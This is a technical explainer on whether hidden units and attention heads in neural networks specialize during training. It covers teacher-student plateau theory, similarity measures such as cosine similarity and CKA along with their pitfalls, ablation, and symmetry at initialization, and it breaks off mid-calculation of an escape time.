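# Measuring specialization inside real neural networks during training

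## What does the theory say should happen inside a network as it learns?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It has one or more layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear curve called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and how steeply, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses one example or a small batch instead of the whole dataset.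 They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the inside of the network at different points in its training.

The loss measures how well a network performs, but not how its hidden units divide the work. In the 1990s, statistical physicists worked out how this division develops in one simple kind of network. At first, all the hidden units learn roughly the same thing, and then the loss stops falling. Eventually each unit specializes in a different part of the task, and the loss falls again. Whether image classifiers and language models go through anything similar is an empirical question, and testing it requires a more precise prediction than that units start out alike and later differ.

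### A student network and a teacher network

Nobody can write down the function that maps a photograph to the word "dog", so it is hard to say how much of that function a given hidden unit has learned. The teacher-student setup avoids this problem by using a network with fixed weights, the teacher, as the target. A researcher runs random inputs through the teacher and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student is trained only on those inputs and outputs, but the researcher also knows the teacher's weights and can compare them with the student's at every step.

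Saad and Solla solved a version with one hidden layer in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995). The student and teacher each take $N$ inputs and add up the activations of their hidden units to produce one output. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve, and every training step uses a fresh example. The generalization error, which serves as the loss in what follows, is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all possible inputs.

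Write $\mathbf{w}_i$ for the list of weights coming into student unit $i$, and $\mathbf{w}^*_n$ for the weights coming into teacher unit $n$. The theory tracks two sets of numbers:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j \qquad\qquad R_{in} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}^*_n$$

The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For vectors of a given length, the result is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. $Q_{ij}$, the student-student overlap (or more generally the unit-to-unit overlap), measures how similar hidden units $i$ and $j$ of the trained network are to each other. A unit's overlap with itself, $Q_{ii}$, is its squared length. $R_{in}$, the student-teacher overlap (or unit-to-target overlap), measures how strongly student unit $i$ aligns with teacher unit $n$. $T_{nm}$ is the overlap between teacher units $n$ and $m$,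 and it never changes.

It may seem surprising that these few numbers could stand in for all the weights. The reason is that an input affects the two outputs only through the sums that the hidden units compute, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{w}^*_n \cdot \mathbf{x}$. Each is a sum of very many small independent contributions, so when $N$ is large the sums jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no properties beyond its variances and covariances, and Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, show that these are exactly the entries of $Q$, $R$ and $T$. Any average over inputs is then a function of the overlaps. For their activation function the generalization error comes out as

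$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sum_{i,j} \arcsin\frac{Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{jj})}} + \sum_{n,m} \arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{(1+T_{nn})(1+T_{mm})}} - 2\sum_{i,n} \arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+T_{nn})}}\right]$$

The error falls as student units align with the teacher and rises as they overlap with each other, so it penalizes duplicate units.

The rates at which $Q$ and $R$ change during training also depend only on $Q$, $R$ and $T$, so a handful of differential equations gives the whole course of learning from the starting overlaps. A student with two hidden units and 784 inputs has 1,568 weights, but seven overlaps (three in $Q$, four in $R$) describe its state. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters. The original derivation was heuristic. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved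 that the average gap between a real training run and the equations shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Their proof requires fresh random inputs, a fixed number of hidden units and a smooth, bounded activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones.

### One run with two student units and two teacher units

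Saad and Solla plotted a run with three units each in the student and teacher networks. Their formulas hold for any number of units, so this example uses two, the easiest case to follow, with perpendicular teacher vectors of length one.

At the start, the student's weights are random and small, and every entry of $R$ is close to zero. A student whose output was always zero would have an error of 1/3. While the weights are small, the quickest way to reduce the error is for both student units to turn toward the teacher's average direction, $\mathbf{w}^*_1 + \mathbf{w}^*_2$, rather than toward different teacher units. The equations therefore give all four entries of $R$ nearly the same rate of growth, and the error drops fast.

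The error then stops dropping, at about 0.012. The equations have a fixed point here, a state in which all the overlaps stop changing, with every entry of $R$ equal to $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ and every entry of $Q$ equal to 1/3. Both student vectors equal 0.41 times the sum of the two teacher vectors, so they point halfway between them. The student's output is one unit's activation counted twice, so it gets the benefit of only one of its two hidden units. Inoue, Park and Okada note in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that a student restricted to a single, double-counted unit could do no better than this.

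The cause is permutation symmetry. Swapping two units of a layer, together with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two units had the same weights, gradient descent would give both the same update at every later step, so they would stay identical. The fixed point is a state with identical units like these. It is a saddle point, where the error is flat but curves down along at least one direction and curves upward or stays level along most others. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so training is slow there.

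The student escapes the fixed point because its two units were never exactly alike. Saad and Solla examined small departures from the fixed point and found the one that grows. Unit 1's overlap with teacher unit 1 rises slightly and its overlap with teacher unit 2 falls by the same amount, while unit 2 does the reverse. The gap grows exponentially, so even a tiny initial difference eventually dominates. Each student unit locks onto one teacher unit and loses its overlap with the other, and the error decays to zero. Chance differences in the starting weights determine which student unit matches which teacher unit, and both outcomes are equally good by permutation symmetry. In a solvable convolutional model, *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) puts the escape time on the order of the logarithm of the input size.

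| | Start | Plateau | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the teacher unit that the student unit will match | near 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Overlap with the other teacher unit | near 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Squared length of each student vector | small, random | 0.33 | 1 |
| Overlap between the two student units | near 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Generalization error | 0.33 or more | 0.012 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the error at the plateau is about 3.5% of the error of a student that outputs nothing, so nearly all the improvement comes before the units have specialized at all. The plateau and the second drop could therefore be easy to miss on a loss curve with a linear axis.

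Actual training runs follow much the same course. Inoue and colleagues simulated a two-unit student with 1,000 inputs and independently drawn random starting weights, and its overlaps passed close to the saddle before separating. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, tracked a two-unit student on more structured inputs, which lie near a low-dimensional surface, as images are thought to. All four entries of $R$ stayed comparable until the student had seen roughly ten examples per input dimension. After that, $R_{11}$ and $R_{22}$ separated from the other two entries, and the overlap between the two student units decayed.

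### The symmetric ansatz and what it means to break it

Because the units behave so uniformly, four numbers are enough to describe most of the run. The ansatz, or assumed form of the solution, has one value for each kind of overlap: $R$ for a student unit and the teacher unit it will end up matching, $S$ for a student unit and any other teacher unit, $Q$ for the squared length of a student vector, and $C$ for two different student units. The symmetric ansatz also sets $R = S$ and $Q = C$. A symmetric phase is a stretch of training in which all units have nearly equal overlaps with every target component. A plateau is a stretch in which the loss hardly falls before falling quickly again. The two coincide in this model, but a real network could show one without the other.

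When $R$ and $S$ stop being equal, each unit has begun to align with its own part of the task, which is specialization. When only $Q$ and $C$ stop being equal, the units have become different from one another, but possibly in a useless way. Differentiation is the broader term for units becoming different in any respect. Saad and Solla's run shows differentiation without specialization. At a learning rate (step size) that is not vanishingly small, each student vector on the plateau has an extra component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors. These components are mostly uncorrelated between units, so $Q$ is larger than $C$ while $R$ still equals $S$.

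There is a question of timing too. For very small learning rates the student vectors stay within the space that the teacher vectors span, and Saad and Solla's expressions for $Q$ and $C$ then imply a neat relation:

$$Q - C = (R - S)^2$$

When $R$ and $S$ differ by 0.1, $Q$ and $C$ differ by only 0.01. The overlaps with the teacher split first, and the similarity between student units responds later, as Saad and Solla observed. The error also lags, because the growing departure from the fixed point doesn't change it to first order. These changes therefore happen "at the same moment" only at the resolution of fairly widely spaced checkpoints.

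### How much depends on the details

Only part of this account holds when the model changes. Students with more units than the teacher still pass through the plateau, but they need not end with one unit per role. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) trained four student units on a two-unit teacher, with suitably rescaled outputs. The student units split into two pairs, each pair sharing a teacher unit. Results for ReLU units are more mixed. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes units that move toward an average direction before specializing, when student and teacher are the same size. But in 2019 experiments by Goldt and colleagues with five student units and two teacher units, every ReLU unit still overlapped with the teacher's units at the end of training, whereas S-shaped units had specialized clearly.

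The plateau is less robust, and depends on both the training method and the data. Inoue and colleagues found almost no plateau under natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the geometry of the model, as long as the learning rate was small enough. Real inputs also vary much more along some directions than others. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, built this into the two-unit problem by giving the input directions different variances. The plateau got shorter as they used more distinct variances, and eventually vanished.

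Width may be the most serious complication, because the classic theory assumes a few hidden units and real layers have thousands. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, let the number of hidden units grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In their analysis, early learning is still collective, but the student learns more than a single unit could. It picks up the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function while each individual student-teacher overlap remains tiny. Strong matches between individual units come later, along with another fall in the loss. The order of events therefore carries over to wide networks, but early learning probably doesn't stall at the level of a single unit. The theory also assumes that the network trains on each example only once. Zhou and colleagues note that this is close to current practice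 for large language models, which go through most of their data once or twice.

### Attention heads

Most language models, and many vision models, are transformers. A transformer for text works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that its layers update in turn. Some layers consist of ordinary hidden units, and others consist of several attention heads side by side. For each token, an attention head computes a set of weights over the earlier or surrounding tokens, extracts information from each, and adds the weighted mixture to that token's numbers. One head might link a verb to its subject while another reads from the previous token.

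Heads in the same layer have the same form and their contributions add up, so swapping two of them with all their weights changes nothing in the output. That is the permutation symmetry of hidden units again, and it makes the same question reasonable for heads. In a simplified attention model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that heads can leave their shared state only because of small asymmetries from the starting weights or from the randomness of training. (Theorists also study a transition that depends on the size of the dataset instead of training time, as in *Attention Head Specialization* (2026).)

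### Four predictions to check

Put together, the classic theory predicts a definite sequence of events, the specialization signature. For hidden units or heads, and for whatever components the task has, it comes to this:

1. Early in training all units learn the same thing, and the network gets about as far as it would with a single unit.
2. The loss then reaches a plateau, during which every unit has nearly equal overlaps with every component of the target.
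3. The overlaps split abruptly. Each unit's overlap with one component rises while its overlaps with the others fall.
4. The loss drops at the same time as the split.

A network that matched all four predictions would be much easier to understand. A flat stretch in its loss curve could mean that its units were about to divide up the task, and a few overlaps would reveal more about its state than the loss does. If units differed from the first step, or specialized gradually while the loss fell smoothly, we would need another account of how they get their roles. There is already reason to doubt that real networks match the theory, because plateaus seldom appear in modern practice. Yoshida and Okada (2020) call this a gap between theory and reality in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*. But they also calculate that inputs with small variance make the plateau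 longer and put it at a lower loss, so some networks may have plateaus that nobody has noticed.

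## What can be measured when there is no teacher network to compare with?

Researchers can compute $Q$ for any pair of hidden units from a network's checkpoints, because it depends only on the network's own weights. $R$ also depends on the teacher's weights, and for an image classifier or a language model, nobody knows the components of the target. Predictions 2, 3 and 4 all concern $R$, so researchers have to test them with substitutes, which can split, or fail to split, for reasons unrelated to specialization.

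### Weights and responses

The most direct substitute for $Q$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two weight vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses it to study condensation, the tendency of units in a layer to form groups with similar outputs.

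Dividing by the lengths removes an ambiguity. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, the network's output stays the same. The unit's raw overlap with every other unit grows tenfold, although nothing about its role has changed, while the cosine stays put. (For S-shaped units the length does matter, because it determines how far an input pushes the unit onto the flat part of its curve.)

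The bigger problem is that units with similar weights may not respond similarly when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The classic theory assumes equal variance in all directions, so there similar weights do give similar responses. For other inputs, Yoshida and Okada define the overlap as $Q_{ij} = \mathbf{w}_i^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_j$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, this is the average product of the two units' weighted input sums. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sums gives the response correlation.

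The cosine between two units' weights can differ greatly from the correlation between their responses. Suppose there are three input directions with variances 100, 1 and 1, such as the overall brightness of an image and two fine details. Unit A has weights (0.3, 0.954, 0) and unit B has weights (0.3, 0, 0.954). Both vectors have length one, so their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they are almost perpendicular. The covariance of their responses is 100 × 0.09 = 9, and each response has variance 100 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.91 = 9.91, so the response correlation is 9/9.91, or about 0.91. The cosine can also be much higher than the correlation. Changing unit B's weights to (−0.3, 0.954, 0) gives a cosine of 0.82 and a correlation of −0.82.

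The correlation is the better guide to what the next layer receives, but not necessarily to specialization. Units A and B correlate because both respond to brightness. If the task depends only on the fine details, they have divided the useful work perfectly despite a correlation of 0.91. In deeper layers, two units' correlation can also drift while their own weights stay fixed, because the layer's inputs change as earlier layers learn.

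Xu and colleagues measured both the weights and the outputs of the channels in one network. It had a single convolutional layer with 32 channels, each of which applies a small filter of 3 × 3 weights at every position of an image. They trained it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. By the end of training, the channels had formed blocks with nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, which they found clearer in the outputs than in the weights.

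Chance similarity is also a serious problem for small filters, so a cosine means little without a comparison to random vectors of the same size. Two random vectors with $d$ entries typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 0.04 for 784 weights but 0.33 for nine. A layer with 32 channels has 496 pairs, and if its 3 × 3 filters were random, the most similar pair would usually have a cosine of around 0.8.

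### Attention heads can have different weights and do the same thing

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ turn a token's list of numbers into two shorter lists, its query and its key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the information to copy, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it back.

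Only the dot product of query and key matters, and applying the same rotation to both leaves it unchanged. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes this rotation symmetry, which also holds for the value and output matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a broader symmetry, in which any invertible change to the query matrix can be cancelled by a matching change to the key matrix.

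Many language models restrict this freedom through rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on the token's position. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), this leaves one rotation and one rescaling free for each pair of coordinates. Even so, rotating a head's queries and keys by 90 degrees in every pair leaves its behavior exactly the same, while the cosine between its old and new query matrices is exactly zero. Two heads that start from independent random weights have no reason to share a coordinate system, so a researcher learns almost nothing from comparing their raw query matrices.

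Rescaling weights can also make gradient statistics misleading. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by a factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor preserves the attention scores, with or without rotary encoding, but changes the sizes of the gradients. Rescaling can therefore change a ranking of heads by gradient size without changing any head's behavior.

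The usual remedy is to compare the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, in which the arbitrary choices cancel. This works well but not perfectly. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one query doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax cancels it, but Bento notes that such a shift can still change the query-key product.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two groups of units by their responses. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers of neural networks. The inputs are two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, with one row for each of $n$ examples and one column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. In its common linear form,

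$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs of examples that are similar according to $X$ are also similar according to $Y$. With a single unit on each side, CKA is just the squared correlation.

CKA doesn't change when the activations are rotated or all multiplied by a constant. This helps when comparing the outputs of two heads, since a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary, but it makes CKA nearly useless for telling whether the units of a layer have specialized. Suppose two units have uncorrelated responses $a$ and $b$, and we replace them with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The original layer has a unit for each role and the new one has two mixtures, but the CKA between them is 1. So a researcher who compares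 whole layers across checkpoints could completely miss a reorganization of the units.

CKA can also be low when nothing important differs. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) moved some of a trained network's responses to 10,000 images in a direction that a classifier could ignore. CKA between the original and altered responses fell quickly toward zero, though the same classifier still separated both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the response to a single image far enough had a similar effect. They also retrained a network to make all its layers look alike under CKA, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. These manipulations are artificial, but they also found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, whose filters looked completely different.

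Some similarity also arises by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated sets of activations is roughly the number of units divided by the number of examples. Two unrelated heads with 64 output dimensions each would score about 0.1 on 640 tokens. Searching for the most similar partner inflates the score further, because it picks the highest of many chance scores. Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by repeatedly shuffling the examples in one set of activations, recomputing the score each time, and counting only similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce. If the reported score is a maximum over many pairs, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over those pairs. In a study of training, it would be sensible to repeat this at each checkpoint, since the chance level also depends on how many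 directions the activations vary in, and that number changes during training.

### Attention patterns

One shortcut for heads is to compare where they attend. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this in *What Does BERT Look At?* for the 144 heads of BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two heads distribute their attention identically and largest when they attend to entirely different tokens. Heads in the same layer tended to attend similarly.

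Heads may be close in this sense because they share patterns that are common to many heads. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, a marker that ends each piece of text. If two heads each put 60% of their attention there and the remaining 40% on completely different words, their divergence is only 40% of the maximum. Attention to nearby tokens is also widespread. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) averaged attention patterns over many inputs and found that in about 90% of the averages, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbors.

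Attention to the separator seems to have little effect, since Clark and colleagues found that changing it hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A head's output is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so they contribute little to the sum. Following Kobayashi and colleagues, a fairer comparison of heads would multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, or compare the heads' outputs directly.

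Two heads with identical attention patterns can still have different functions, since they can read the same token and copy different information from it. Conversely, one head's function can be divided between two heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to split a head into two that keep its attention pattern and each produce a share of its output, with no effect on the network.

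It helps to use more than one measure, because each fails differently and agreement between them is more convincing than any single result. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, compared heads by the cosine distance between their attention scores and by the CKA between their outputs. Both measures indicated less redundancy in the Differential Transformer, a design that subtracts one attention pattern from another, than in a standard transformer.

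### Ablation

All the measures so far describe resemblance. Ablation measures how much the network depends on a unit or head by switching it off and recording how much the loss rises. There is surprisingly poor evidence that removing a head with a near-duplicate raises the loss only a little.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a similar experiment on a language model with 144 heads. They replaced one head's attention with a fixed average pattern, measured the immediate rise in loss, and repeated this for each head. They then tested whether several scores predicted that rise, including redundancy, the highest cosine similarity between a head's output and that of any other head in its layer. Across the 118 heads whose patterns they could approximate well, the rank correlation between redundancy and the rise in loss was −0.013, effectively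 zero. Replacing a head from the most redundant quarter raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.32% on average, compared with 0.033% for a head from the quarter ranked safest by the best score.

This result comes from one model at one checkpoint, and the intervention is milder than ablation because the head keeps copying information from the current input. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a similarity score as a measure of whether a head matters.

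The effects of single ablations also don't sum to the effect of ablating several heads together. When Li and colleagues replaced 36 heads that each had little effect when replaced alone, perplexity rose by 4.1%, more than three times what the average effect of replacing one would suggest. Other heads can compensate for a missing one until several are gone.

The choice of what to put in the head's place matters as well, and the two-unit student from the classic theory shows why. On the plateau its units are duplicates, yet deleting one raises the error by 0.08, because the output is a sum and half of it has vanished. If the other unit's output is doubled to make up for this, the deletion costs nothing. The formula for the generalization error gives these values:

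| | Start | Plateau | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two units | near 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in error after deleting one unit | near 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| The same, with the other unit's output doubled | near 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

### Why heads can differ without being specialized

The first row of the table shows why every substitute for $Q$ needs to be interpreted with caution. The units are as different at the start, when they have learned nothing, as at the end, when each has its own role. This is because random initial weight vectors are nearly perpendicular in a layer with many inputs. Low similarity between heads can therefore mean either complete specialization or no learning at all. The bottom row distinguishes the two cases, because the units can replace each other only until they specialize.

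Training can also add useless differences, like the extra components in Saad and Solla's run. One solvable model of attention has a phase in which heads differ without any benefit.

Attention heads can become different during training without taking on distinct functions, and it is hard to tell in practice which has happened. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still in progress, follows all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Within each layer, the spread of the heads' query-key products widened over roughly the first 20,000 steps and did not narrow again. The post calls this consistent with heads taking on distinct functions, but it is equally consistent with heads whose weights merely grow to different sizes, and the post doesn't test what the heads do. The refined local learning coefficient, an estimate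 of how complex a component's weights are, can also establish only differentiation, because two heads can follow different curves without having useful roles.

### Human labels in place of the teacher

To estimate $R$ itself, researchers measure how well each unit matches a property that people can label. For image networks, this is often the class of the picture, and the class selectivity index compares a channel's strongest class response with its response to the other classes. For language models, researchers often use grammar.

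Clark and colleagues treated each BERT head as a tiny classifier. For every word in a set of sentences that linguists had annotated, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's guess, and checked whether the two had a given grammatical relation. They also tried the simplest possible rival, a rule that always picks the word at some fixed distance. Some of their results were:

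| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun and its determiner ("the") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

A head that always looked one word to the right would do just as well as the head for noun modifiers, which would seem fairly specialized without the right-hand column. The direct-object result is much harder to explain by a fixed position, and it is probably as close to a large entry of $R$ as this method can get. The attachment score in the last row pools all the relations and confirms that no single head handles grammar as a whole.

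These scores also come from the best of 144 heads, picked separately for each relation, so they are somewhat inflated, as in the search for a most similar partner. The labels don't correspond neatly to heads either. One head came first for four different relations, including adjectives and auxiliary verbs. It may have four functions, or a single function that linguists divide into four. Clark and colleagues also found a head that consistently linked possessives differently from the annotators, which would count as error if one took the labels literally.

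The biggest problem is that the list of labels is incomplete, while Prediction 2 concerns the overlaps with *every* component of the target. If all the heads score equally badly on forty grammatical relations, they could be in a symmetric phase, or they could already have specialized in things nobody labeled, such as copying names or closing brackets. Low scores on human labels are therefore only weak evidence that a head hasn't specialized, though high scores can be good evidence that it has.

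To avoid labeled data, Bento uses a number $\rho$ that measures how strongly a head's query-key product can vary with the distance between tokens. In four language models, $\rho$ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with scores for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. The strongest induction heads all had low $\rho$, but so did many other heads. Bento describes $\rho$ as a measure of capacity, meaning what a head's weights allow, which doesn't show whether the head uses that capacity.

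### Averages and checkpoints

Predictions 3 and 4 are about timing, and averaging over heads or training runs can hide the events they describe. In the Pythia data, many heads changed abruptly, but at different steps, even within a layer. If each of a layer's 16 heads jumps at a different time, the layer's average rises in 16 small increments and looks like gradual change. Averaging over training runs can hide plateaus in the same way. How long a student stays on the plateau depends on tiny differences in its starting weights, so the average of many loss curves can slope down smoothly even when each curve has a sharp drop. Yoshida and Okada avoid this by plotting all their runs on top of each other.

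Positive and negative cosines can also cancel in an average. If 16 of Xu and colleagues' 32 channels pointed one way and the other 16 pointed exactly the opposite way, the mean cosine over all pairs would be −0.03, about what random filters give, even though the channels would amount to a single filter and its negative. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation.

Training programs usually record the loss far more often than they save the weights, so a researcher may know the step at which the loss dropped but only that the units specialized sometime between two widely spaced checkpoints. If the loss also dropped between those two checkpoints, the researcher can't tell which happened first.

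The choice of measure also affects when the split appears to happen. For slow learning in the classic model, $Q - C = (R - S)^2$. Suppose that $R - S$ grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 steps and that the smallest detectable gap is 0.05. When $Q - C$ reaches 0.05, $R - S$ is already 0.22, having passed 0.05 about 1,500 steps earlier. A researcher who can measure only the similarity between units, and therefore only $Q - C$, would date the split about 1,500 steps too late, and with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart would probably never notice the delay.

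## Do randomly initialized networks ever have a symmetric phase?

The theory's prediction that hidden units begin by acting alike is about their overlaps with the target, so low weight similarity at step zero doesn't contradict it. Random units have nearly orthogonal weights, but they also have almost no overlap with the target, so their overlaps are all close to zero and therefore close to each other. The symmetric phase comes later, when training has made the overlaps large but hasn't yet made them different.

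### Identical units stay identical

Random networks never reach the most extreme kind of symmetry, in which two units have exactly the same weights. In Saad and Solla's model, a training example $\mathbf{x}$ changes the weights of student unit $i$ by

$$\Delta \mathbf{w}_i = \frac{\gamma}{N}\,(t - s)\, g'(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $t$ and $s$ are the outputs of the teacher and the student, and $g'$ is the slope of the activation function. All units share the same error $t - s$ and the same input. Only the slope depends on $i$, and it depends on nothing but $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Two units with equal weights therefore get equal updates on this example and on every later one.

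If training also adjusts the outgoing weights, those have to be equal too. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) proves that two units in a layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights stay equal for any learning rate and any sequence of batches. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent doesn't separate them, because both units receive the same batch. They separate only if something treats them differently, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

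Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, gave all the channels in each layer of a deep convolutional network identical starting weights and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced every computation to be exactly repeatable, each layer in effect had only one channel, and the network reached only 24.8% accuracy. They then let the graphics processor add numbers in no fixed order, as it normally does, which causes slightly different rounding errors in different channels. Accuracy rose to 95.4%, the same as with random starting weights.

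So exact symmetry is extremely fragile. The identical start usually put training a few epochs (passes through the data) behind. On some hardware, runs that relied on rounding errors alone stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance level, for an unpredictable number of epochs.

The layers above must also preserve differences between channels. In a second network, Blumenfeld and colleagues gave some layers starting weights that average all the incoming channels, which cancels small differences between them. The network reached 93.5% with three such layers out of 13, 44.9% with seven, and 29.8% with all 13.

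None of this happens with ordinary random weights. For two units with $N$ incoming weights each to be equal, $N$ pairs of random numbers have to coincide, and for continuous distributions the probability of that is zero. (Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the probability negligible instead of exactly zero.)

### Different units can have equal overlaps

Suppose each starting weight has standard deviation $\eta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\eta$ is the initial weight scale, not the learning rate. Each student vector then has length close to $\eta$. If the teacher vectors have length one, every entry of $R$ starts with mean zero and standard deviation $\eta/\sqrt{N}$. With $\eta = 1$ and 10,000 inputs, this standard deviation is 0.01. The overlap between two student units is just as small, and each unit's overlap with itself is about 1.

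The symmetric ansatz assumes $R = S$ and $Q = C$. A random initialization almost satisfies the first condition, with a gap of about 0.01, but badly violates the second, with a gap of about 1.

Yoshida and Okada consider the limiting case of infinitely many inputs, in which the student vectors are exactly perpendicular and every entry of $R$ is zero. The overlap equations can't break this symmetry. All the entries of $R$ stay equal as they grow, even though the two units start with different weights. This symmetry is weaker than that of identical units because it holds only in the equations, which average over all possible examples. In an actual run, random examples change units with different weights by slightly different amounts, so small differences appear in $R$.

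Training then moves both units toward the saddle point, and the cosine between them rises from about 0 to nearly 1. This approach is the symmetric phase, so it develops during training rather than being present at initialization.

The rise in cosine is a much less reliable sign of the symmetric phase in real networks. Every update is a multiple of the input $\mathbf{x}$, so a weight never changes if its input is always zero. MNIST has such inputs because some corner pixels are black in every image. As an extreme case, suppose two units each start with a random vector of length one on these weights, and training then adds the same plateau weights, with squared length 1/3, to both. Their dot product is about 1/3 and their squared lengths are 4/3, so their cosine is only about 0.25. Their responses are still identical, with a correlation of 1, and they have the same overlaps with the target.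 Comparing raw weights would therefore miss the symmetric phase almost completely.

### How long the escape takes

The units leave the saddle when the small differences in $R$ have grown large. For two units, the relevant difference is

$$d = \frac{R_{11} + R_{22}}{2} - \frac{R_{12} + R_{21}}{2}$$

Swapping the two student units changes the sign of $d$ and nothing else, so $d$ and $-d$ must grow at the same rate. This rules out a constant term in the equation for its growth, and close to the saddle the equation is simply $d' = Cd$, where $C$ is a positive constant. The solution is

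$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

The starting difference is typically about $\eta/\sqrt{N}$. Setting $d(\tau)$ equal to some threshold $\delta$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the escape time:

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C}\left[\ln\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\eta} + \ln \delta\right]$$

For $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5, it comes to:

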